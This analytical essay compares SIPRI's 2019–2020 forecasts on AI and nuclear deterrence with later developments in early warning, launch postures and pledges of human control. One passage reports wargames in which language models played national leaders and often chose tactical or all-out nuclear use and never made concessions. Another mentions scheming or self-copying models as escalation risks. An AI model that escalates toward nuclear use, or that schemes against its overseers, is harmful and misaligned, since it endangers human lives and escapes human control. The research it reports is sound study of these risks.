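# SIPRI's 2019–2020 volumes on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk, checked against later events

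## The three volumes and how their expectations can be checked

Between May 2019 and April 2020, the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control, published three volumes of essays on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear weapons, deterrence and the risk of nuclear war. AI is a loose name for computing techniques that let machines do tasks that once required human thought. The essays focus on machine learning, building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand, and on autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once started.

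The authors wanted to know how these techniques would affect strategic stability. The editors, following the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig, define this as a state in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent. That confidence rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A government that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to fire early, or even first.

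The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the two-year project, and each volume grew out of a regional workshop. Vincent Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which has 14 authors and followed a workshop in Stockholm in May 2018. Lora Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, published under the same title in October 2019. Its 13 authors came from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and their workshop took place in Beijing in September 2018. Petr Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian volume, which has eight authors from India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Russia and the Netherlands and followed a workshop in Colombo in February 2019. Because Topychkanov also wrote for the first volume, the three volumes have 34 different authors, including a computer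 scientist, two UN disarmament officials, a Japanese lieutenant colonel, a retired Indian rear admiral and a campaigner against autonomous weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a joint report from June of that year, drew the project together and added studies of the eight declared nuclear-armed states. It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Its five authors share responsibility for the report, but all three editors of the trilogy state that the views in the essays belong to their authors and not to SIPRI. The contributors sometimes contradict one another, even about facts, so it is nearly always wrong to attribute a prediction in the trilogy to SIPRI itself.

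### From a warning to a launch order

John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, writing in Boulanin's volume, pictures the control of nuclear weapons as a dumb-bell. One weight is the early-warning system of satellites, radars and processing that detects a missile attack under way. The other is the response, which nobody can call back once the missiles have left their silos. On the bar between them, people assess the warning and decide. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a state makes that decision and transmits the order. Machines already do much of the work in both weights. Borrie worries that they will spread along the bar until the weights touch, so that a fault in detection could lead directly to a launch.

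Under launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands, so it must finish all assessment during the incoming missiles' short flight time. Topychkanov, in an essay for Boulanin's volume, describes launch on warning as the main principle of Soviet nuclear planning until the end of the cold war.

The best-known test of such a system came on 26 September 1983. At about half past midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command center for Oko, the Soviet warning satellites, when his display showed five missiles coming from the United States. He had to judge whether the alarm was real and, if it was, report it at once to his superior. More senior people would decide whether to launch. According to Topychkanov in Boulanin's volume, Petrov and his team reviewed the available intelligence but could not be certain that the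 alarm was false. Petrov reported a false alarm anyway, and he was right; the satellites had picked up a reflection off clouds.

Accounts differ on why Petrov did so. Borrie says he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, knowing how massive the Soviet reply would be. Topychkanov and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, also writing for Boulanin, stress a gut feeling. The difference matters for AI. If Petrov reasoned from context, he did something that Borrie thinks machines still do badly and that an air force can teach its officers. A hunch is harder to plan for. Horowitz worries about automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output and stop questioning it. A future officer in Petrov's position, used to software that is almost always right, might pass the alarm on.

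However, Oko was one of several sources of information about a possible attack, and Topychkanov notes that the others did not support the alarm. The incident therefore does not show that one man single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Topychkanov still judges that the risk of a mistaken order was high at the time.

Soviet leaders also looked for a way to take the hurry out of the decision. If retaliation was certain even after their own deaths, they could afford to wait. In 1974 the government began work on Perimetr, a highly automated command system that entered service in 1985. Topychkanov, in Boulanin's volume, sets out how it works:

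1. A person puts the system on alert, or it goes on alert by itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. The system sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff. If the president is alive and within reach, the General Staff passes the request on and returns the answer.
3. If no answer comes, the request goes to the "nuclear briefcase", known as Cheget.
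4. If that brings no answer either, the request goes to any command center of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles.
5. Only when all of these stay silent does Perimetr start a retaliation with whatever weapons remain.

Authorized commanders can see every change in Perimetr's status and cancel it at any stage. Topychkanov concludes that the design keeps a human in the loop, but grants that it also allows fully automated operation. Both statements can be true only because the system proceeds when commanders are silent. They can stop it as long as they are alive and connected, but it reaches the last step without anyone's approval.

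Borrie describes a different arrangement in the same Boulanin volume. In his account, Perimetr is only a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders by radio when other links are gone. He calls the wider system Dead Hand, a name Topychkanov avoids because he finds no support for it in open Russian sources. The leadership first issues a preliminary command. The system then checks for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic, radiation and air-pressure readings, and tests whether its links to the leadership still work. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who fire the rockets. Humans therefore take the final step, but Borrie questions how much of a safeguard this is when the officers have drilled repeatedly to follow a checklist.

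Neither version involves machine learning. Borrie compares the system to an automated telephone exchange. The Soviet Union built it because it feared for its second-strike capability, a fear that can arise without modern software. Russia froze Perimetr in 1995. The commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces announced in 2011 that it was working again, and a former chief of staff of the same forces confirmed this in November 2018.

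### The shared outlook and the regional differences

This history helps explain why most authors expected AI to worsen old nuclear dangers more than create new ones. Boulanin argued in his conclusion that automation had been part of nuclear forces for decades, so the risks and some of the remedies were familiar. Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich named no-first-use doctrines and lower alert levels as two such remedies. Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae disagreed with the majority, arguing that machine learning makes new types of attack possible, such as data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a system learns from.

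In the joint report, Boulanin and colleagues also expected AI to enter nuclear weapon systems at a "slow and steady" pace, as military technology typically does. Boulanin had argued a year earlier that adoption would be slow because the nuclear field is conservative (the US military was still coordinating nuclear operations with 8-inch floppy disks) and because opaque software is hard to test and certify. His contributor Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, was less sure that caution would prevail, and thought the performance gains might "prove irresistible" to developers and their sponsors. Saalman saw AI integration in East Asia speeding up and outpacing national strategies. The expectation of slow adoption is therefore best read as applying to nuclear systems themselves, not to military AI in general.

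Contributors also agreed that a capability can be destabilizing even if it does not exist. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, as Boulanin summarizes his essay, argued that a state might take dangerous steps just because it believed an adversary's AI could defeat its second strike. Such mistakes are easy to make because AI is software, which outsiders cannot readily measure. Boulanin and colleagues went further, arguing that a rival's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, might be enough to cause alarm.

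Boulanin reported a common understanding that the discussion of AI and nuclear risk could "only be speculative", since nobody could predict the technology well and military planners published little about their intentions. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone as the deciding trigger for nuclear use. They thought geopolitical tension, lack of communication and poor signaling of intentions would matter at least as much.

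The regional volumes differ mostly in what their contributors feared. The Euro-Atlantic essays draw on the cold war and treat the false alarm as the typical accident. Saalman found Chinese and Russian concern about the opposite error, a "false negative", in which the victim fails to see a disarming strike coming. A faster and more automated warning system looks hazardous to someone afraid of false alarms but protective to someone afraid of missing an attack. Saalman's contributors also wrote at length about asymmetry, since AI could help weaker states catch up and make stronger ones bolder. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to widen the idea of strategic stability to include conventional forces and states without nuclear weapons.

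Topychkanov found that India and Pakistan were at an early stage of adopting military AI. Several of his contributors saw both benefits and dangers in it, since surveillance that reassures one country can make the other doubt that its weapons would survive an attack. The two countries are so close that leaders would have only a few minutes to assess a warning and act, which makes the problem worse. Topychkanov adds that Indian writers often object to analysing South Asia on its own, because that leaves out China, the nuclear threat that concerns India most.

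### Three questions to put to each expectation

Checking forecasts of this sort against later events means asking whether the expectation was definite enough to be proved wrong, whether the event happened, and whether there is public evidence that AI contributed to it.

Many of the volumes' expectations can't be tested. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that AI in nuclear weapon systems could have both stabilizing and destabilizing effects, depending on the country and the region, which no event could contradict. They also held that the question was not whether nuclear forces would adopt the recent advances in AI but when, how and by whom. That claim is stronger, but it has no date, so events could confirm it but not refute it. In Boulanin's volume, Horowitz made a more testable claim, that states that doubt their second-strike capability are more likely to automate than secure ones. He would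 be wrong if the most secure nuclear powers automated furthest.

Dates and documents usually make it easiest to establish whether an event happened, but that does not settle what caused it. In his essay for Boulanin, for example, Horowitz feared that a weaker nuclear power might adopt launch on warning because it expected to lose a conventional war fought at machine speed. He also pointed out that the danger comes from speed rather than autonomy itself, and that hypersonic weapons could have the same effect. A country could therefore move to launch on warning, as Horowitz feared, for reasons unrelated to AI.

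Secrecy makes it hard to find evidence of AI's role. Borrie observed that nuclear-armed states share little about their warning and command systems, and Saima Aman Sial of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, writing in Topychkanov's volume, found hardly any public literature on AI in nuclear weapon systems. Such gaps can last for decades. More than thirty years after Perimetr entered service, Topychkanov reported two incompatible accounts of it in Boulanin's volume. According to a standard reference book that Podvig edited, Moscow never activated the full system and used only the command rockets. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, described its full operation and said that upgrades continued. A machine-learning model in a warning center would be harder still to verify because, unlike Perimetr's rockets and bunkers,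 it can't be photographed by satellite. Where the public record contains nothing on AI's role, the question should be left open, since the lack of evidence neither rules AI out nor confirms the forecast.

Conditional warnings need to be assessed separately. Horowitz warned in Boulanin's volume that if a state fully automated its early warning, no Petrov would be there to stop a false alarm, though he thought this step unlikely. If no state takes it, the warning is untested and is not evidence for or against his foresight. The warning would be weakened if a state automated its early warning and then went years without a dangerous false alarm, but only slightly, because such accidents are rare. Horowitz's judgment that states would keep people in the process is a separate expectation, which could have proved wrong.

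## AI in early warning and command, and who decides to launch

In his chapter of the Euro-Atlantic volume, Boulanin expected machine learning to do more for early warning than for command. It could find correlations across different kinds of intelligence, help predict when a rival was preparing its nuclear forces, and let a surveillance drone recognize unusual troop movements by itself. This would help commanders understand a threat better and might give them more time to decide.

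Boulanin saw no comparable change coming soon in command and control. These systems already relied heavily on automation, and machine-learning software was too hard to predict and explain to be trusted in them. He added that a state could automate its command much further with ordinary rule-based software, as the Soviet Union had done with Perimetr, but the nuclear-armed states seemed to agree that they should not. On this view, people remain in the launch decision because of a political choice, which better AI does not change by itself. He expected smaller improvements, such as better protection against jamming and long-endurance drones that could relay messages when satellites fail.

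Stoutland, writing in Boulanin's volume, thought that better algorithms could in principle reduce false alarms from US warning radars, which have to tell missiles from aircraft and birds. His evidence for this was thin, since he cited an ornithology study that compared six machine-learning algorithms for classifying radar signals. Unlike bird researchers, developers of warning software have no recordings of the event they most need to detect, a large nuclear attack, so they have to train it on tests and simulations. Stoutland also asked whether officials would be comfortable acting on a system whose workings nobody could describe simply.

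Borrie, Sauer and Stoutland all expected people to keep the launch decision, but all three hedged. Borrie found it hard to imagine leaders explicitly handing the decision to machines in the near future, but thought the Soviet experience showed that movement in that direction was possible. Sauer called continued human control "relatively safe to assume" for the foreseeable future, then added "hopefully". Stoutland saw agreement on this in the United States, but suspected that countries with a less secure second-strike capability might choose differently. Rickli thought an automated launch unlikely and worried more that an algorithm would give wrong information to the people deciding.

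### When fewer false alarms do not help

Stoutland's hope for fewer false alarms and Horowitz's fear of automation bias can both be correct. The number of false alarms that go unquestioned each year is the total number multiplied by the share that operators fail to question, so AI could reduce the total while automation bias increases the share.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old warning system produces ten false alarms a year. Its operators know its faults and accept only 5% of the false alarms without question, which gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. New software then cuts the false alarms to one a year. Because the software is nearly always right, the operators get out of the habit of checking it and accept 50% of its false alarms without question. That gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, the same as before.

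A tenfold cut in false alarms therefore helps only if the share that operators fail to question rises less than tenfold. If training held that share at 20%, the new software would reduce unquestioned false alarms to 0.2 a year. At 80%, there would be 0.8 a year, more than with the old system. An outsider who knew only that the software had improved could not tell which case applied.

An unquestioned alarm need not lead to a launch, because other sensors may contradict it, as they did in Petrov's case. If a second source exposed nine in ten of these alarms as false, the number would fall from 0.5 a year to 0.05. But that protection depends on the sources being independent. If one model merges the data from every sensor before an officer sees any of it, a single fault can distort the whole picture. Borrie had a related worry and cited several scholars of accidents who warn that hidden interactions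 between parts of a command system can have catastrophic results. The false alarms that remain after an upgrade may also be the ones that look most like a real attack, which would be the hardest for a person to catch.

### What states have put into service

The floppy disks that Boulanin mentions belonged to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which the US military first fielded in 1963. The US Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage in June 2019, a month after his volume came out. The replacement did not involve machine learning.

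US plans are more ambitious. Stoutland cited an estimate that modernizing the country's nuclear forces would cost over $1 trillion over 30 years, including more than $40 billion for command and early warning. He expected the new digital equipment to create opportunities to use machine learning. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. This statement of policy does not show which software is already in use.

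Sethi (2026) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that AI is increasingly part of nuclear architectures, if only through the systems that gather intelligence, process data and identify targets. This is plausible, and it fits Borrie's remark in 2019 that it would be surprising if states were not already using machine learning for such work. But Sethi does not name a warning center or command post that uses such software.

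In Boulanin's volume, Topychkanov wrote that Russia's warning system had decayed since the Soviet collapse and that the military had upgraded Perimetr, but he did not report machine learning in either. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that Chinese strategists believe AI could make nuclear command faster and more resilient, but could also overload leaders with information in a crisis. Jiang adds that scholars know little about how far any country has applied AI militarily. Britain and France have made public promises about human control but have said little about the software in their command systems. Both keep missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack, so they have less reason to rush a decision.

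The public record is therefore consistent with the slow adoption expected in SIPRI's volumes, but it would look much the same if states had adopted the software quickly and kept it secret. The evidence is stronger for the volumes' expectation about launch decisions. No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, and most have promised to leave that decision to humans.

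### An older picture of AI

The volumes describe AI as it was in 2018 and 2019. Horowitz wrote only about narrow AI, software designed for a single task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Sauer wrote that machine learning needed large amounts of data, was opaque, and could fail spectacularly when a task differed slightly from its training. He thought no machine would match Petrov's judgment in the foreseeable future.

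Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond in ordinary language, have made the word "narrow" outdated. The same model can write software, translate a treaty and play a head of state in a crisis game. It can also reason about context, such as why an attacker would send only five missiles. But it may not do so reliably, and on that point Sauer's other criticisms still apply.

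The summary of Boulanin's volume also advised policymakers not to worry about super-intelligent systems that learn to resist human control, and to worry more that militaries would overlook the limits of existing AI. The warning about limits remains sound, but the reassurance has become harder to defend. Jiang's list of possible triggers for escalation now includes models that secretly pursue their own aims (scheming), models that copy themselves, and agents whose behavior drifts over time. There is no public evidence of such a model in a nuclear command system, so the advice has not yet failed in the setting it was meant for.

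### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models act for fictional nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

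In the best-known of the newer experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total.

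In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for limited strikes. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the highest. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline.

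The rules partly explain these results. On each turn the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but territory usually settled the outcome. Some scenarios included a warning to the models that their opportunity might not come again. Payne considers the objection that the cold war setting steered the models, and replies that they behaved very differently from one another in it. That is a fair reply about the setting, but it does not show how the models would behave if the rules rewarded escalation less.

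Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than counting by choice would. Each game had two players, and the games ran for 329 turns in total, so an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would have included at least one use. Choices in a real game depend on one another, so this calculation doesn't estimate the models' true rate, but it shows that they could have avoided nuclear weapons on most turns and still used them in 95% of games.

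Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, counted individual answers instead. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers.

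The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Some disagreement was to be expected because they used a setting that allows some randomness, but a model that may give a different recommendation when asked again is hard to rely on for advice.

Changing the language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a simple game in which one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. In a version where the nuclear-armed side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English runs included an instruction to reason only in English, it launched in 93% of them, compared with 37% when the instruction was to reason only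 in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure rests on about 30 runs. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear bombing, but could not inspect the training data to check. The models therefore remain opaque, and brittle in Sauer's sense.

None of these three experiments put a human officer alongside the model, so they cannot measure automation bias. They also do not show how a model would perform after a military had adapted it, tested it and set procedures for its use. There is no public sign that any state lets a language model decide whether to go to war. The results are more relevant to the role that Jensen and colleagues describe, in which a model shapes the assessments and options that reach the people in charge. A leader could keep full authority over the launch and still be choosing from options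 that would have been different if the model had been used in another language.

### Promises of human control

Boulanin and colleagues recommended in 2020 that states agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. Boulanin's 2019 volume had raised the possibility of a legally binding agreement to keep launch decisions under human control. Two UN officials who wrote for it, Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, wanted states to begin the discussion under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which was due for a review conference in 2020. They thought codes of conduct and political pledges might keep up with the technology better than formal law.

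The pandemic delayed the conference until August 2022, and it ended without an agreed final document because Russia objected to passages about a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. That year, however, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons.

More promises followed in 2024. In September, sixty countries endorsed a statement at a summit on military AI in Seoul. According to Sethi, it affirmed human control where AI is used in nuclear command, but the United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear weapon states to endorse it. In November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, the US Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the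 principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that had promised human control in some form. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea. But the United States and Russia both voted against one attempt to write the principle down, a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

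The promises cover different things. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French promise also covers actions that inform the decision, which could include using software to assess whether an alarm is real. Jiang gives the principle another purpose, which is to secure the national leadership's absolute control by stopping other people as well as machines from making unauthorized decisions. An automatic system that a leader had approved in advance might satisfy Jiang's version, but it would not satisfy a rule that somebody must decide at the moment of launch.

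Commanders can cancel a launch by Perimetr, but it goes ahead if they all stay silent, which shows how hard it is to separate a human launch decision from an automated one. Borrie cites the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, who argued that US missile crews following preset launch instructions are really part of an automated system, so the presence of humans is not a sufficient test either. A useful definition of human control would have to state who must exercise judgment, at what point, with what information and with how much time.

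Governments have reasons to leave those details open. A precise rule could reveal how their command systems work, and rivals still could not check compliance. Sethi accepts that such commitments cannot be verified, but argues that every nuclear-armed state has an interest in keeping them. Jiang wants the United States and China to resume talks on strategic stability and compare what each means by human control.

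Sethi also proposes more specific rules. One would physically separate the launch command from warning and decision-support systems, so that no software fault could pass directly between them. Another might prohibit AI from drawing up ready-made policy options for leaders. These rules come closer to the concrete limits that SIPRI's authors called for in 2020, but the promises made since then include neither rule.

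## Launch postures and uncrewed nuclear weapons in Russia, China and North Korea

A government can keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons and still leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether to launch. In his essay for Boulanin's volume, Horowitz tried to work out which governments would accept that risk.

He argues that a state has reason to automate more of its early warning if it doubts its second-strike capability and fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Such a state values speed, and software can spot the signs of an attack faster than people can. The state also has reason to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, ships or submarines, whether remotely steered or autonomous. A vehicle that follows preloaded instructions needs no radio link that an enemy could hack, and one that can wait underwater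 indefinitely is hard to find.

Horowitz worried most about a weaker nuclear power's fear of losing a conventional war at machine speed. Besides adopting launch on warning, such a state might authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation). In the worst case, which Horowitz thought unlikely, it would strike first.

Horowitz gave no dates or probabilities, but he did rank states. He considered the United States relatively secure, Russia generally secure but afraid of American conventional forces, and North Korea much weaker than either. If he was right, automated retaliation and uncrewed nuclear weapons should appear in North Korea and Russia before they appear in the United States.

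### China's early warning counterstrike

Horowitz did not discuss China in that essay, but Saalman did in her volume, after reviewing 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books. Chinese analysts feared that China would fail to detect a stealthy, precise American strike. In her chapter on uncrewed platforms, Saalman wrote cautiously of "alleged" Chinese discussions of launch on warning. In her concluding chapter, she was firmer and listed launch on warning among the signs that China was taking a more offensive stance. She feared that China would automate its command system to avoid missing an attack, which would make a false alarm more likely.

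Two years later, researchers found three fields of new missile silos in China's northern deserts. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts the number of silos at about 320. The US Defense Department concluded that China was working towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", which the department treats as equivalent to launch on warning.

According to the latest assessment from the renamed US Department of War, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025), China probably made progress towards the posture in 2024 and will probably keep refining it for the rest of the decade. China added two satellites with probable infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. Its warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes.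 Large ground radars can then confirm the alarm. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, as a counterstrike would require. They have probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos.

A missile from the continental United States needs roughly half an hour to reach China, so an alert after four minutes would leave about 26 minutes. In that time, officers would have to confirm the attack, reach the leader, get a decision and launch their own missiles. A missile fired from a submarine nearer the coast might take half as long. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) cites Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who expects such a posture to leave only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

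Outsiders can photograph silos and radars but must infer the orders that govern them. China describes the satellites as communications satellites. Cheng agrees with the Pentagon that China is probably adopting the posture, but is unsure how much confirmation China will require and how many of its missiles it will keep on alert. Even so, Saalman's forecast has held up well. She made it before anyone outside China had reported the silo fields, and most of the evidence since then supports it.

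The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not address the details, The Edge Singapore reported. He accused Washington of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal and said China kept its forces at the minimum its security required. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 repeated the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

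Launch on warning does not strictly break China's no-first-use pledge, since China would fire only after an enemy had fired. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow the pledge in its doctrine and exercises, though its leaders might abandon it if they thought the regime was about to fall. A false alarm is the harder case, because China's leaders would start a nuclear war while believing that they were retaliating.

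There is little evidence that AI has anything to do with the change. In its account of the counterstrike posture, the Department of War describes satellites, radars and missiles but does not mention AI. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket engine without machine learning. China may well use newer software to sort the data, but no public source shows that it does, or that the posture depends on it.

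Fear of American AI could also have influenced China. China's mobile missiles survive because an attacker cannot be sure where they are. In Saalman's volume, Li Xiang of the China Shipbuilding Information Center argued that the United States could use AI to work out their deployment rules, routes and launch sites, and so remove the uncertainty on which China's deterrent rests. A Chinese participant at Saalman's workshop warned that American advances could reduce China's second strike to a "third strike", and that China would then have to take countermeasures in advance. These remarks show that some Chinese specialists connected AI with the survival of the arsenal, but not that the leadership built silos or satellites for that reason.

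Letting officers launch nuclear weapons without the leader's approval, one of Horowitz's possible outcomes, looks unlikely in China. Cheng argues that Xi would hesitate to allow it because he has concentrated power and purged the commanders of the missile force. Distrust of officers could in principle make automated launch more attractive, but in 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

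### North Korea's order to retaliate

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on the country's nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the system that commands them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The targets include the enemy's command.

The law describes no sensors, software or machine that would start the strike, although the word "automatically" suggests a comparison with Perimetr. Officers with sealed orders could carry out the strike. The law requires people to retaliate in a given situation, whereas an automatic system would detect the situation and act without them. North Korea has never shown that it has such a system.

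The order still fits Horowitz's argument, because it amounts to conditional pre-delegation by a state with good reason to fear decapitation. South Korea has openly planned for strikes on the North's leadership. Under the same law, Kim Jong Un has sole authority over nuclear weapons while he is alive and in contact, but the order means that an attacker cannot expect to escape retaliation by killing him.

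The danger is that someone could misjudge whether the condition has been met. The law does not limit the condition to a nuclear attack, so a conventional strike on a bunker might be enough. Officers who lost contact with Pyongyang in a crisis would have to judge whether the cause was an attack, a cyber operation or a broken cable, and a person with firm orders could get this wrong as easily as a machine could. In April 2024 state media reported a drill using a command system called the "nuclear trigger", but did not claim that the system could fire by itself.

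North Korea has also announced an uncrewed nuclear weapon. In March 2023 its state news agency reported that an underwater drone called Haeil, the Korean word for tsunami, had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 meters before detonating a test warhead. North Korea says the drone is meant to destroy ships and ports with a radioactive wave. The agency reported more tests that spring and in January 2024. South Korea's military said the North had probably exaggerated or invented the first claims, and no outsider has confirmed that the drone can carry a working nuclear warhead.

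Haeil is therefore better evidence for Horowitz's view of what an insecure state would want than of what North Korea can do. It is also weak evidence about AI, because the agency says development began in 2012, and because a vehicle can follow a preset underwater course with the kind of navigation torpedoes have long used.

### Russia's doctrine and the Poseidon

In Boulanin's volume, Topychkanov expected Russia to move away from automated retaliation. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had 39,197 warheads when Perimetr entered service, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, only 1,420 of them deployed. An American first strike might leave too few for mass retaliation, especially if the United States again placed intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Russian planners were therefore considering an offensive posture, built around a limited nuclear strike made early enough to stop an attack.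 This posture would need flexible plans and new weapons, and Perimetr would matter less.

The treaty that banned those missiles ended in August 2019, three months after the volume appeared. In November 2024 President Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The previous version, from 2020, allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The new one allows it if such an attack poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack was already a ground for nuclear use. The new doctrine adds reliable warning that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing the border.

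Russia has made part of the shift that Topychkanov described as a possibility, which neither refutes nor fully confirms his analysis. It lowered its declared threshold, but it did not announce a policy of striking before an attack begins, and it still calls nuclear weapons a last resort. The wider warning condition matters for the risk of accidents because drones and cruise missiles are harder to identify and track than ballistic missiles, and most of them carry conventional explosives.

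Topychkanov connected one new weapon with an offensive posture, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle launched from a submarine. He reported that Russia planned to bring it into service before its armament program ended in 2027. On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before and that its reactor had started and run for some time. Three days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry it. The test was real progress, but Poseidon has run on its reactor only once and is not yet in service, and the deadline is a year away.

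Poseidon's reported speed makes it poorly suited to the role Topychkanov gave it. Boulanin cites a range of 10,000 kilometers and a top speed of 56 knots, or about 104 kilometers an hour, so traveling the full range would take about four days. It would therefore be of little use for stopping an attack already under way, unless Russia had placed it near its target beforehand. It makes more sense as a retaliatory weapon that avoids American missile defenses by traveling underwater. In Saalman's volume, Vasily Kashin, a Russian specialist in military affairs, describes Poseidon as a way to strengthen Russia's second strike.

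Poseidon is also autonomous because radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so nobody can steer it continuously from shore when it is deep. Topychkanov thought that it could in theory receive orders through a long trailing antenna wire, but asked how Russia could keep that link without revealing the vehicle's position. Whatever Russia's policy on launch decisions, a commander who sends Poseidon out may therefore be unable to call it back.

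### Crews on American bombers

The United States offers a test of the opposite prediction. Its new nuclear bomber, the B-21 Raider, was reportedly designed to fly with or without a crew. Horowitz expected the Air Force to keep people aboard. He cited General Robin Rand, then head of the bomber force, who said in 2016 that he wanted a human in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. Boulanin agreed and cited a 2013 Air Force report expressing doubt that uncrewed aircraft would ever be acceptable for nuclear strikes.

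They have been right so far. The B-21 first flew in November 2023, with a crew, and in 2025 Rand's successor, General Thomas Bussiere, recommended that it carry one pilot and one weapon systems officer. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Washington has since put more money into building the bomber faster. The policy of flying it with a crew has lasted, but a later government could still use the option to fly it without one.

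The case against uncrewed bombers is less obvious than Horowitz made it seem. Ballistic missiles also carry no crew and steer themselves to their targets after launch. Boulanin noted that leaders could send out an uncrewed aircraft and then recall it, which might give them more time in a crisis than a missile would. That advantage depends on a secure radio link, and an insecure state may choose autonomy because it does not trust the link.

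### Finding submarines at sea

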